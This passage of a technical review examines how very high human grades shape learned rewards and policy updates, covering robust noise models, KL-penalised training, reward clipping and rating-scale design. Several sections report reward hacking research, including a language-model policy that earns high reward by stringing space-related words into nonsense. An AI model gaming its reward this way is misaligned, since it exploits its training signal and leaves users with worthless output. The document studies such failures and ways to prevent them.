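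Student-t noise goes further, because past a certain size, an error's pull weakens as the error grows. The Student-t distribution looks like a bell curve with heavier tails, so it allows for occasional large errors. The table compares errors of 900 and 100 under a Student-t distribution with a scale of 100 and 4 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom give heavier tails).

| Loss | Cost of the larger error, relative to the smaller | Pull of the larger error, relative to the smaller |
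|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 81 times | 9 times |
| Huber, δ = 100 | 17 times | The same |
| Student-t | 14 times | About half |

Jylänki, Vanhatalo and Vehtari (2011), in *Robust Gaussian Process Regression with a Student-t Likelihood*, explain how outliers affect a Gaussian process. Under Gaussian noise, every observation keeps its influence however far it lies from the others. Under Student-t noise, the model can reject up to m outliers in a region if it has at least 2m observations there. When two observations conflict, either could be the outlier, so the model may assign high probability to two quite different rewards and little to anything in between. Student-t noise also leaves no exact formula for the predictions, so the program has to approximate them.

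*Robust Bayesian Optimization with Student-t Likelihood* (2017) uses the heavier-tailed model only to identify outliers. The program then removes them and fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the remaining data. The paper recommends waiting for some rounds of data before classifying anything as an outlier. This advice would be hard to follow in a trial like the first one with the robot hand, which ended after six grades.

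### Recent work on noisy labels

Two papers from 2026 test more elaborate ways of handling bad labels in language-model reward models. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, propose SelectiveRM, which discards labels that contradict those of similar answers. SelectiveRM matches the labelled examples to the model's predictions, and a match gets a high penalty if the texts differ in meaning or if the label and the prediction disagree. It leaves the share of the data with the highest penalties unmatched, so those examples do not affect training.

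Pan and colleagues took three public datasets, flipped some of the training labels and tested the models on unaltered labels. On HelpSteer, a set of human-rated answers, SelectiveRM cut the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 compared with ordinary training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns harmful answers, it cut the error from 0.089 to 0.057. The method worked best when it discarded about as much of the data as they had corrupted, but someone with real ratings would have to estimate that share. They acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones are.

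Pan, Yang and colleagues' other method, *CleanRM* (2026), estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. It calibrates these estimates with a small set of trusted labels, which a developer could get from experts or by having several people label the same answer. It then adjusts the training loss so that, if the estimates are right, the errors cancel out on average. In the tests, 5% of the training data kept its original labels and served as the trusted set. Ordinary training on the corrupted HelpSteer labels gave an R² of −0.187, which is worse than predicting the average every time, while CleanRM reached 0.343. A version that assumed the same error rate for every answer reached 0.100.

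Pan and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to memorised noise. That may be part of the cause, but flipped labels also distort the predictions of a model that memorises nothing. If a fifth of the labels in each class are flipped, a model that learns the averages perfectly will predict 0.8 for an answer whose correct label is certainly 1.

Neither paper tests what happens to an extreme grade. Both turned the datasets' ratings into two classes before training, so an outstanding answer and one slightly above the cut-off received the same label. The experiments show that reward models can benefit from ignoring or correcting wrong labels, but not how to treat a correct label that is unusually large.

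### Error or emphasis?

The main objection to robust fitting is that it discards deliberate emphasis along with mistakes. Daniel and colleagues argued for numerical grades partly because raters can use them to show emphasis. The first grasp to lift the box after a long run of failures deserves a grade far above all the others.

How much that grade raises the learned reward depends on the grades given to similar attempts. With θ0 at 300, a lone grade of 900 leads to a most probable reward of about 814 under the robust model, which uses the Student-t noise from the table. The ordinary model with s at 100 gives 810, so robust fitting makes little difference here. If four other attempts with exactly the same features got 100 each, the ordinary model predicts 254 for that outcome and the robust model predicts about 110, so the 900 has almost no effect on the robust prediction.

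This is a good result if the rater's hand slipped on the slider, but the rater may have responded to something that the features leave out. Jylänki and colleagues list missing explanatory variables and measurement failures among the sources of outliers. In the grasping trials, where fingertip forces were the only features, four crooked grasps and one level grasp could have produced the same forces, and all five grades would have been correct. Ignoring the 900 would make the model more accurate for the typical grasp with those forces, but it would discard the only evidence that a much better grasp was possible. It would be better to add a feature for the box's orientation.

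Asking the rater to grade the same attempt again is often the simplest check. With s fixed at 100, a single grade of 900 gives a prediction of 810. A second grade of 100 lowers the prediction to 474, while a second grade of 900 raises it to 853. Daniel and colleagues' program never asks for a second grade. Doing so whenever a grade is far from its prediction would add few requests, since such grades should be rare.

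A second grade can reveal a slip, but a rater who habitually exaggerates may write 900 both times. A lower second grade doesn't prove that the first was a mistake, because ratings can fall as the learner improves, as MacGlashan and colleagues found. A rater might give a superb grasp 900 when it is new and 500 once such grasps have become common. It would help to show the original comparison attempts again, or to ask the rater directly whether they meant the grasp to count for that much more than the others.

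## How does a peak in the reward pull the policy?

A peak in the learned reward changes the robot's behaviour through the policy update, and algorithms differ in how strongly they respond to it. Depending on the settings, a single very high grade can dominate the policy after one update or move it barely further than a modest grade would.

### Weighting attempts by their rewards

Relative entropy policy search, the algorithm that Daniel and colleagues used, gives each attempt in a batch a weight proportional to

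exp(R/η)

Here R is the attempt's predicted reward, and η is a positive number that controls how much more weight the best attempts get. An attempt whose predicted reward is η points higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The full algorithm first subtracts a baseline from each reward, but the baseline cancels out when all the attempts start from the same situation.

If a batch of four attempts has predicted rewards of 100, 200, 300 and 400, and η is 200, the best attempt gets about 46% of the weight. If its predicted reward were 1000 instead, it would get about 94%.

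| Predicted rewards | η | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300, 400 | 200 | 10%, 17%, 28%, 46% |
| 100, 200, 300, 1000 | 200 | 1%, 2%, 3%, 94% |
| 100, 200, 300, 1000 | 740 | 15%, 17%, 19%, 49% |

Suppose the four attempts bent a finger joint by 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. With the first set of weights, the new policy is a bell curve centred on about 31 degrees with a standard deviation of 10. With the second, it is centred on 39 degrees with a standard deviation of 4, so the robot will try little besides close copies of the 40-degree grasp, even if the rater gave that grasp a high grade by mistake.

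The exponential also gives extra weight to settings with variable rewards. With η at 200, settings that always earn 300 get an average weight of 4.48 before the program scales the weights to add up to 100%. Settings that earn 100 half the time and 400 the other half get 4.52, although their expected reward is only 250. Raising η to 740 reverses the order, with 1.50 for the reliable settings and 1.43 for the variable ones.

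### A limit on each step

The last row of the table shows the effect of the step limit. The algorithm chooses η so that the KL divergence between the old and new policies stays within the user's bound. The divergence between the weights and four equal weights is about 0.14 in the table's first row and about 1.11 in the second. If the bound is 0.14, the algorithm can't use the second set of weights and has to raise η to about 740.

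The attempt with a reward of 1000 then gets 49% of the weight, compared with 46% if its reward were 400. The shares of the other three change from 10, 17 and 28% to 15, 17 and 19%. A still higher grade would change little, because under this bound the top attempt's share always stays below 50% and the others can only move closer to 17% each. So in a single update, one huge grade mainly evens out the weights of the other attempts.

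This can even move the policy the wrong way. In the finger joint example, the policy now centres on 30.4 degrees. After a grade of 400, it would have centred on 30.8 degrees, slightly closer to the best attempt. The policy ends up further away because the attempt at 30 degrees, which had been pulling it in the right direction, lost a third of its weight.

Losing these distinctions deprives the robot of useful guidance if the grasp with a reward of 300 really was better than the one with 100. But if all three grasps dropped the box and their rewards differ only because of noise in the grades, the robot is better off ignoring the differences. This is one way a very high grade can help a robot that rarely succeeds.

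The step limit also makes the unit of the scale irrelevant to the update. If every reward is ten times as large, the algorithm sets η ten times as large and the weights stay the same. The relative spacing of the rewards still matters.

The policy keeps shifting toward the peak over later updates. If the robot keeps choosing among the same four options and the rewards don't change, the option with a reward of 1000 gets 49% after one update, 75% after two and 95% after three. With a reward of 400, it gets 46%, 69% and 90%. The higher reward speeds up the shift only slightly, and in both cases the robot has a few rounds in which new grades could correct a mistake.

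### How a high grade can stop the questions

New grades can correct a mistake only if the program requests them. In the grasping trials, the program used a score called the probability of improvement. A very generous grade for one attempt lowers this score for attempts unlike it, and can even stop the program from requesting grades for the rest of a round.

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 350 for an ungraded attempt, with a standard deviation of 200. The attempt differs so much from the best graded one that the best grade doesn't affect this prediction. With the same model settings as before (θ0 at 300 and s at 100), the scores are as follows.

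| Best grade so far | Score of the ungraded attempt | Score of the best graded attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40% | 34% |
| 1000 | 0.06% | 15% |

The best graded attempt also has a score, because the model treats part of its grade as error, so its true reward could be higher than the grade. After a grade of 400, the ungraded attempt has the higher score, and the program requests a grade for it if λ is 1.5. After a grade of 1000, a graded attempt has the top score, so the program requests no more grades in that round.

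The robot may then never learn that a very different kind of grasp also deserved a 1000. This follows from the formula and the stopping rule, but Daniel and colleagues did not test it.

In expected policy divergence, a later method by Daniel and colleagues, the learner requests a grade for an attempt only if the grade would change the policy. For policies with many parameters, they compute the change from the weights of the attempts. In the batch of four, raising the best reward from 400 to 1000 changes the weights by a KL divergence of 0.56 if η stays at 200, but by only 0.025 under the step limit, just above the threshold of 0.02 they used on the simulated arm. With a tight step limit, the learner may therefore not request a grade even when it could turn out to be exceptional.

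### The same exponential in language models

Developers often train language models on a learned reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The policy maximises

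E[R(y)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

where y is an answer drawn from the policy π, π_ref is the reference policy, and τ is the weight of the penalty. The policy that does this best has an exact formula, which Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, use as the starting point for a method of training video generators:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/τ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

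Like the robot's algorithm, this formula multiplies old probabilities by an exponential of the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer once in a thousand times, and every other answer earns the same lower reward. The best policy gives that answer 13% of the time if its reward is 5τ higher than the others', and 96% of the time if it is 10τ higher.

The peak has such a strong effect because τ stays fixed, whereas the robot's algorithm raises η when the rewards spread out. Some developers adjust τ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which restores much of the protection. The two methods also measure distance from different policies. The robot's algorithm measures each step from the latest policy, so many small steps can take it far from where it started. The penalty on a language model depends on the total distance from a fixed reference policy.

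### Rare answers with enormous rewards

The penalty may fail to protect the policy if a few very rare answers have enormous rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for heavy-tailed rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−tx) with t above zero; the bell curve is light-tailed.

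The construction raises the combined probability of all answers with rewards above some threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward. As t grows, the policy has to change less and less, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

Suppose the lowest reward is 1, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. The average reward starts at 1.5 and rises by about 15 in every row of this table.

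| Threshold | Share of answers above it in the new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 |

If rewards followed a bell curve, raising their average by 10 standard deviations would need a KL divergence of at least 50. But a policy in the table's last row behaves almost exactly like the reference and still earns far more reward on average. If the enormous rewards are errors, its answers are no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

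If the errors and an answer's real quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the expected quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice, and they give an example of what can go wrong without it. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and the reward model makes errors only on middling answers. If these errors spread more widely than quality does, an answer with an extremely high reward is nearly always a middling one with a large positive error. Selecting for ever higher rewards then brings the average quality back to the middle of the curve, even though the errors average out to zero at every level of quality.

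They also had two publicly available reward models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and had one of the two score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although the rewards that the larger model gave to random text were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If a policy produced the best of these 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 and it would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which is very little for that much divergence. They could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the search doesn't rule out extreme rewards elsewhere.

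The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training. A learner also has to produce an extreme answer before it can learn from that answer's reward, and the answers in the last row of the table start with a probability of one in a thousand trillion.

### A peak has to be within reach

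How quickly a peak in the reward pulls the policy depends on how often the policy produces answers that benefit from the peak. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* through reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the current policy's answers to a prompt.

The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train the policy very slowly, because the gaps between its rewards can be small enough to leave little variance.

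If one answer earns h points more than all the others and the policy gives it with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p)h². A success that happens once in a hundred attempts and is worth 10 points gives a variance of 0.99, almost the same as the variance of 1 from a success that happens half the time and is worth 2 points. A high reward can therefore make up for rarity, but only if the learner samples the rare answer. A one-in-a-million success would have to be worth 1,000 points to give the same variance, and a learner that samples a few thousand answers would probably never see it.

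Razin and colleagues also proved that a peak can help a policy learn. In their example, a reward model gets almost every comparison between answers wrong but gives one very good answer a much higher reward than the rest. A simplified policy learns from this model in a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that the policy initially gives the good answer. It can take arbitrarily longer to learn from a model that ranks the answers perfectly but with tiny gaps between their rewards. The peak can be useless to a policy that almost never gives the good answer, so whether it helps depends on what the policy can already do.

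The argument for giving an exceptional grade to a robot's first successful grasp is that it makes small improvements easier to distinguish from noise in the grades, provided that the robot has succeeded at least once. If the robot fails 99 times in 100 and a success is worth 100 points more than a failure, raising the success rate by one percentage point adds only 1 point of expected reward. If a success is worth 1000 points more, the same improvement adds 10 points.

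Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They first put the rewards on a common scale, because otherwise doubling every reward would quadruple the variance. One reward model ranked responses perfectly but had deliberately compressed gaps between their rewards. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the less accurate ones, and the policy trained on it improved significantly more slowly.

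After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in the true reward. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, but they agree with the theory.

For the first couple of passes, training on one of the less accurate reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under less accurate models and could fall. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward but, because it was inaccurate, not the largest gains in true reward. Large gaps between rewards make a policy change faster, whether or not the change improves the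 true reward.

### Clipping, squashing and normalising

Developers often change the reward model's rewards before using them to update the policy. Clipping replaces every reward above a ceiling with the ceiling. Squashing passes rewards through a curve that flattens towards the top, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Normalising puts the rewards on a standard scale, for example by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, or by mapping the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 (min-max scaling).

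The table applies each method to the batch with a peak of 1000.

| Method | Rewards afterwards |
|---|---|
| Clipping at 400 | 100, 200, 300, 400 |
| Sigmoid of (R − 200)/100 | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73, 1.00 |
| Subtracting the average, dividing by the standard deviation | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |
| Min-max scaling | 0, 0.11, 0.22, 1 |

Clipping gives a superb attempt the same reward as a very good one. The sigmoid keeps their order but makes them almost equal, since rewards of 700 and 1000 become 0.993 and 0.9997. Both kinds of normalising keep the peak's relative height and compress everything else.

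If the best attempt had earned 400, the attempt with a reward of 300 would have had a standardized value of +0.45, and a learner that reinforces positive values would repeat it more often. The peak raises the average and lowers this value to −0.28, so the learner avoids a decent attempt that it would otherwise have reinforced.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared these methods on a 2-billion-parameter language model. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward model. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one of their policies strung technical and space-related words together into nonsense.

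They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that uses a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. Another language model then judged the trained policy's answers against its answers from before PPO, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
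| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0% |
| Subtracting the running average, dividing by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Min-max scaling | 67% |
| Sigmoid, centred on the reward of a reference answer | 71% |

Dividing by the standard deviation sets no ceiling on the reward. Clipping does, but it probably failed because its ceiling rose with the running average as the policy found answers with higher rewards. When Fu and colleagues used fixed ceilings instead, lower ceilings reduced reward hacking.

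They think very large rewards do much of their harm through the critic, which has trouble learning to predict them and then causes overly aggressive updates. Consistent with this explanation, the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic. On one model, GRPO's win rate was even slightly higher with untreated rewards (about 84%) than with the sigmoid (81%).

GRPO already limits peaks, much as the robot's step limit does. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. With five answers, as in these experiments, the largest possible result is 2. An answer gets this result when the other four tie below it, no matter how far ahead it is.

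Flattening the top of the scale makes sense when the reward model is least reliable there. The centred sigmoid gives the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the answer to the reference answer. Fu and colleagues found that this estimate tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 but predicted them poorly above that. They also found that the sigmoid did little to improve the best policy reached during training. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training at the right time.

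A policy gets almost no guidance when its rewards already lie on the flat part of the curve. SHIFT uses a reward model meant to distinguish real videos from generated ones. Ye and colleagues avoided the sigmoid because it gave too weak a signal when the reward model was confident, and they used clipped raw scores instead.

*Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) proposes a compromise for image and video generators. The treated reward rises almost one for one with the raw reward while the raw reward is well below a target, then gradually levels off. The rewards of real samples determine how gradual the change is. The method therefore preserves most differences among poor and middling attempts but not those near the top.

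Extremely low rewards can also hurt performance. In *LongR* (2026), a method for training language models to reason over long documents, one part of the reward had no lower limit. Clipping it at −1 raised the score on a long-document question-answering test from 36.2 to 37.0, a small gain that appeared in all five subsets.

### When the peak is deliberate

These experiments provide little evidence about very high grades that a rater gives on purpose. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, training pushed the policy toward high rewards that no person had given, so limiting them did almost no harm. Limiting deliberate grades can change which behaviour has the highest expected reward. In the earlier choice between a certain 6 and an even chance of a 3 or a 20, a ceiling of 8 cuts the gamble's expected reward from 11.5 to 5.5, so the learner picks the safe option against the rater's wishes.

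Kwa and colleagues make the same objection with the example of an agent that trades stocks. Its real profits are heavy-tailed, and if its developers squeeze them into a narrow range, the agent has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. They add that clipping can still work well when the reward was never the true goal. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, for example, routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

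Capping a reward model's predictions at the top of the rating scale could remove some false peaks while keeping a rater's emphasis. The robot's scale stops at 1000, but a reward model can predict more, as in the earlier example where the curve rose to 1,077 at an outcome nobody had graded. A fixed ceiling of 1000 would cut off the excess and leave every deliberate grade unchanged, but it would not remove false peaks within the scale.

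## How do the range and number of steps of a rating scale change the reward?

A rater who thinks one grasp is far better than the rest can show it only if the rating form allows a grade far above the others. Suppose a person watches six grasps in the order below and grades them on four forms.

| What the person sees | Good or bad | Five steps | Slider from 0 to 100 | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
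| The box stays on the table | Bad | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The box lifts, then slips | Bad | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| The hand holds the box askew | Good | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| The hand holds the box level | Good | 4 | 85 | 85 |
| The hand also keeps its grip when shaken | Good | 5 | 100 | 150 |
| The hand also sets the box down gently | Good | 5 | 100 | 400 |

A rater who can only answer "good" or "bad" can't tell the robot that a level grasp is better than a crooked one if she calls both good. But if she rates many grasps, and calls crooked ones good 60% of the time and level ones 95% of the time, a model fitted to her answers will predict a higher reward for the level ones. The model still can't separate two kinds of grasp that she always calls good.

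The slider has 101 whole-number steps, but the last two grasps still get the same rating, as they do on the five-step form. The rater had already given the fifth grasp 100, so she could not rate the sixth any higher. This is a ceiling effect, and it is a particular problem for a learning robot, whose best attempts tend to come last. If she had given the fifth grasp a 95, the ratings would have kept the two grasps in order, but the gap would have been 5 points instead of 250.

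### How much emphasis a scale allows

A limit on the grades also limits how much risk they can justify. Suppose the robot can either hold the box askew every time or try something that produces the sixth grasp if it works and leaves the box on the table if it fails. The gamble has the higher expected reward if its chance of success exceeds

(g − L)/(H − L)

where g is the grade for the crooked grasp, L the grade for failure and H the grade for the sixth grasp. With the open-ended numbers, a 14% chance is enough. The slider requires 58% and the five-step form 50%. On the good-or-bad form the gamble can never win, because the crooked grasp already earns the top reward.

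Multiplying every reward by the same number changes nothing, so the slider's range does not prevent stronger emphasis. The rater could have divided her open-ended numbers by four and entered 1, 8, 15, 21, 38 and 100, which would have brought the required chance back to 14%. But she would have needed to know in advance how good the best grasp would be.

The number of steps sets a firmer limit on which gambles the reward can favor. On a scale with n evenly spaced steps, a gamble between the top and bottom grades has a higher expected reward than a guaranteed grade one step above the bottom only if its chance of success exceeds 1/(n − 1). That threshold is 25% for five steps, 1% for the slider and 0.05% for the grasping robot's scale from −1000 to 1000.

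The slider's limit of 100 also restricts how large a mistaken rating can be. If the rater types 4000 instead of 400 on the open-ended form, the robot will prefer the gamble at any chance above 1.4%.

### How many steps can a person use?

A rating scale may have more steps than a rater can tell apart. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people had to identify tones, tastes or shapes one at a time. In one, Pollack played tones of different pitch and asked listeners to name each by a number. Listeners never confused the tones when there were only two or three and rarely did with four, but they often did with five or more.

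Such experiments measure, in bits, how much a person's answers reveal about what they saw or heard. Each bit doubles the number of alternatives, so b bits correspond to 2^b steps that a person could use without error.

| What people judged | Bits | Distinguishable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of a line | 1.6 | 3 |
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.25 | 10 |
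| The same, with a longer look | 3.9 | 15 |

The average over all the qualities was 2.6 bits, which Miller gives as about 6.5 categories. He adds that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the hunch that finer scales would add little, and that the results for pitch supported that hunch.

Widening the range doesn't help people tell many more levels apart. When Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, it had little effect on how many bits of information listeners' judgments carried. Listeners who could tell apart five high tones, and also five low ones, could not tell all ten apart when he mixed them. Similarly, a rater who can sort early failures into five kinds and later successes into five kinds may not be able to tell all ten apart on one scale.

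Hake and Garner's 1951 pointer experiment is directly relevant to the choice between a slider and a few labels. Some observers could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the positions that the experimenters might show. Both groups conveyed about 3.25 bits, so the extra numbers neither added information nor reduced it.

These figures are only a rough guide to grading robots. Each tone had a correct answer, which Pollack told his listeners after every attempt, whereas a grasp has no correct grade and varies in several ways at once. People convey more information about things that vary in two ways, but less than the sum of what they convey about each separately. For the position of a dot in a square, they reached 4.6 bits, compared with the 6.5 expected from two separate judgements. Separate grades for firmness and straightness might therefore give the learner more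 information than a single grade for the whole grasp. Nizami, in *Memory model of information transmitted in absolute judgment*, questions the whole interpretation in terms of transmitted information and proposes one based on memory, but people confuse the tones under either interpretation.

### Numbers or ordered categories?

A program can treat the labels 1 to 5 as numbers or as ordered categories. If it treats them as numbers, every step counts the same, even if the rater thinks the step from 4 to 5 is worth three times the step from 3 to 4. Five-step scores for language models have the same problem.

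If the program treats the labels as ordered categories, it assumes a hidden reward with boundaries between the categories. A 4 then means only that the reward lies between two boundaries, which needn't be evenly spaced. An ordinary classifier would discard too much information, because it would ignore the order of the labels as well as their spacing. It would treat predicting a 1 for an attempt labelled 5 as no worse an error than predicting a 4.

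White and colleagues have raters sort short clips into ordered classes. Their reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip and adds these up into a return R. The program then puts the returns of all the rated clips on a scale from 0 to 1:

r = (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

The boundaries depend on how often the rater used each class. Suppose nine clips have normalised returns from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and a tenth has a return of 1. A strict rater calls five clips bad, four ok and one good. The program puts the lower boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth clips, at 0.45, and the upper one halfway between the ninth and tenth, at 0.9. For a lenient rater who calls two clips bad, three ok and five good, the boundaries are at 0.15 and 0.45. A clip with a return of 0.6 therefore counts as ok for the strict rater and good for the lenient one.

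The program then calculates the probability of each class for each clip:

Q(i) = exp(−k(r − B_i)(r − B_{i+1})) / Z

B_i and B_{i+1} are the boundaries of class i, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a higher k moves them closer to 0 or 1. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is the sum over all clips of −log Q for the class the rater chose. With the strict rater's boundaries and k at 30, the top clip has an 84% chance of being good and a 16% chance of being ok. It adds 0.18 to the loss if the rater called it good, 1.8 if she called it ok and 17 if she called it bad. The loss therefore depends on the order of the classes.

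### What happens to an exceptional grade

Suppose the strict rater would have graded the grasp in her one good clip 400 on the open-ended form. She can't enter that grade when she has to choose a class. If she keeps the top class for that clip alone, the program can learn that such grasps are rare, but not how much better they are.

The loss can even penalize a large gap between the best clip and the rest. A hypothetical second reward model leaves the best clip at 1 but shrinks the other nine returns to a tenth of their size, so that they run from 0 to 0.08. It ranks the clips in the same order and, once the program has moved the boundaries, still puts each one in the right class. But its total loss is 4.8, compared with 0.9 for the original model, because the nine lower clips are so close together that their classes are hard to tell apart. With k at 1, the losses are nearly equal, at 9.3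 and 9.2. How much the method flattens a peak therefore depends on k, a setting the rater never sees.

Differences within a class also get lost. Under White and colleagues' formula, the probability of the top class keeps rising past the middle of its range, although they describe a class as most probable in the middle. In the example, the probability of "good" is 70% in the middle of the class, at 0.95, and 84% at 1. The loss therefore pushes every clip in the top class towards the same value, whether the grasp was good or superb. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't try to distinguish clips within a class, and suggest adding comparisons to do so.

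### How many classes worked best?

White and colleagues tested two to eight rating classes on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The researchers think eight classes were too many for each to have a clear meaning. This fits Miller's figures, but the test had only three runs for each number of classes and one rater, a co-author who knew the method.

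They also used a program as the rater, with ten runs per setting. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, more classes gave better results. On Quadruped, which has four legs, more classes gave worse results. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, later published scores for the same method, also averaged over ten runs:

| Task | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
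|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 633 | 606 | 723 | 798 |
| Quadruped | 454 | 308 | 228 | 200 |
| Cheetah | 163 | 239 | 205 | 235 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 342 | 403 | 350 | 307 |

The trends on Walker and Quadruped are fairly clear, but most of the differences on the other two tasks are small compared with their standard errors, which range from 16 to 61 points.

The decline on Quadruped must come from how the learner uses the labels, because six-class labels hold at least as much information as two-class or three-class labels. In the original test, White and colleagues divided the possible rewards into equal ranges, so the boundaries for six classes include those for two and three. Merging neighbouring classes would therefore recover the coarser labels exactly.

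In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) also used a program as the rater on Quadruped, and six classes did better than two at every value of k. With k at 1, which they suggest as a starting point, six classes scored 478 and two scored 149. The standard error for six classes was large, at 138, and they call the paper a work in progress. Still, these tests favoured more classes, while the other tests of the same method on the same task favoured fewer. Rose, White and colleagues attribute the cases where adding classes hurts to uneven classes, which arise because most ratings come early in training, when the robot's behaviour is nearly random.

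Wu and colleagues also used the ratings to guide the policy directly, by adding a term meant to push it away from clips in every class except the top one. The term had a weight of 1 for the lowest class and about half as much for each class above it. These weights are another set of distances that the raters didn't choose. Adding the term raised the scores in most of their tests. The largest reported gain, on Quadruped with five classes, may be a copying error, since the score and its standard error are identical to those for Walker with four.

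### Good-or-bad ratings from ordinary users

In a user study by White and colleagues, 20 participants each trained a simulated robot twice, for 30 minutes with ratings and 30 minutes with comparisons. The ratings had only two classes, so the study can't show whether a scale with more steps helps.

The robots trained on ratings did about as well as the others, or better, on Cheetah and on a swimming task. Both methods also taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and the researchers preferred the backflip learned from ratings. Participants found rating less demanding and less discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

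Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Each rating or comparison carries at most one bit, so ratings could supply more information in the same time. But each comparison involves two clips, so participants got through more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute.

### Learning from ranks alone

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose R4, a method that needs no boundaries between classes. R4 picks one clip from each class, predicts each clip's return and ranks the clips by predicted return, from 0 upwards. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its class number. If three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

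R4 uses "soft" ranks because exact ranks, which don't change until two returns swap places, would give the program no guidance for small corrections. Soft ranks change gradually as the returns move and match the exact ranks once the returns are far enough apart.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that score every clip from a higher class above every clip from a lower one. The proof assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function and sorts clips by it without error, that the reward model can represent this function, and that the ranks are exact. A second theorem allows each rank to be off by up to about 0.39 when there are five classes.

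The guarantee covers only the order of returns. Returns of 3, 6 and 8 fit three classes perfectly, and so do returns of 3, 6 and 20, although the two sets can lead to different best policies. With exact ranks, R4's loss doesn't shrink the gap between the top return and the rest, as the older loss can, but it doesn't preserve that gap either. The size of the gap depends on the network, how it was trained and any penalty on large rewards.

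The assumption of equal spacing also returns when the rater is inconsistent. Kharyal and colleagues show that with noisy labels, the best rank for a clip is its average class number. A clip that gets a 0 half the time and a 4 half the time averages 2, so it ranks above a clip that always gets a 1. Averaging treats the steps between classes as equal, so this order is right only if such averages are meaningful. They note that the method still finds the correct order unless the noise reverses the order of the average ratings.

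### Tests of R4

Kharyal and colleagues first compared the two losses on the same simulated ratings, with five runs each. When a robot arm had to reach for a target, R4's average final score was −20, compared with −39 for the older method. R4 also learned faster on a double pendulum, but the final scores didn't differ reliably. When they varied the number of rating classes on the reaching task, R4's results stayed stable while the older method's changed considerably.

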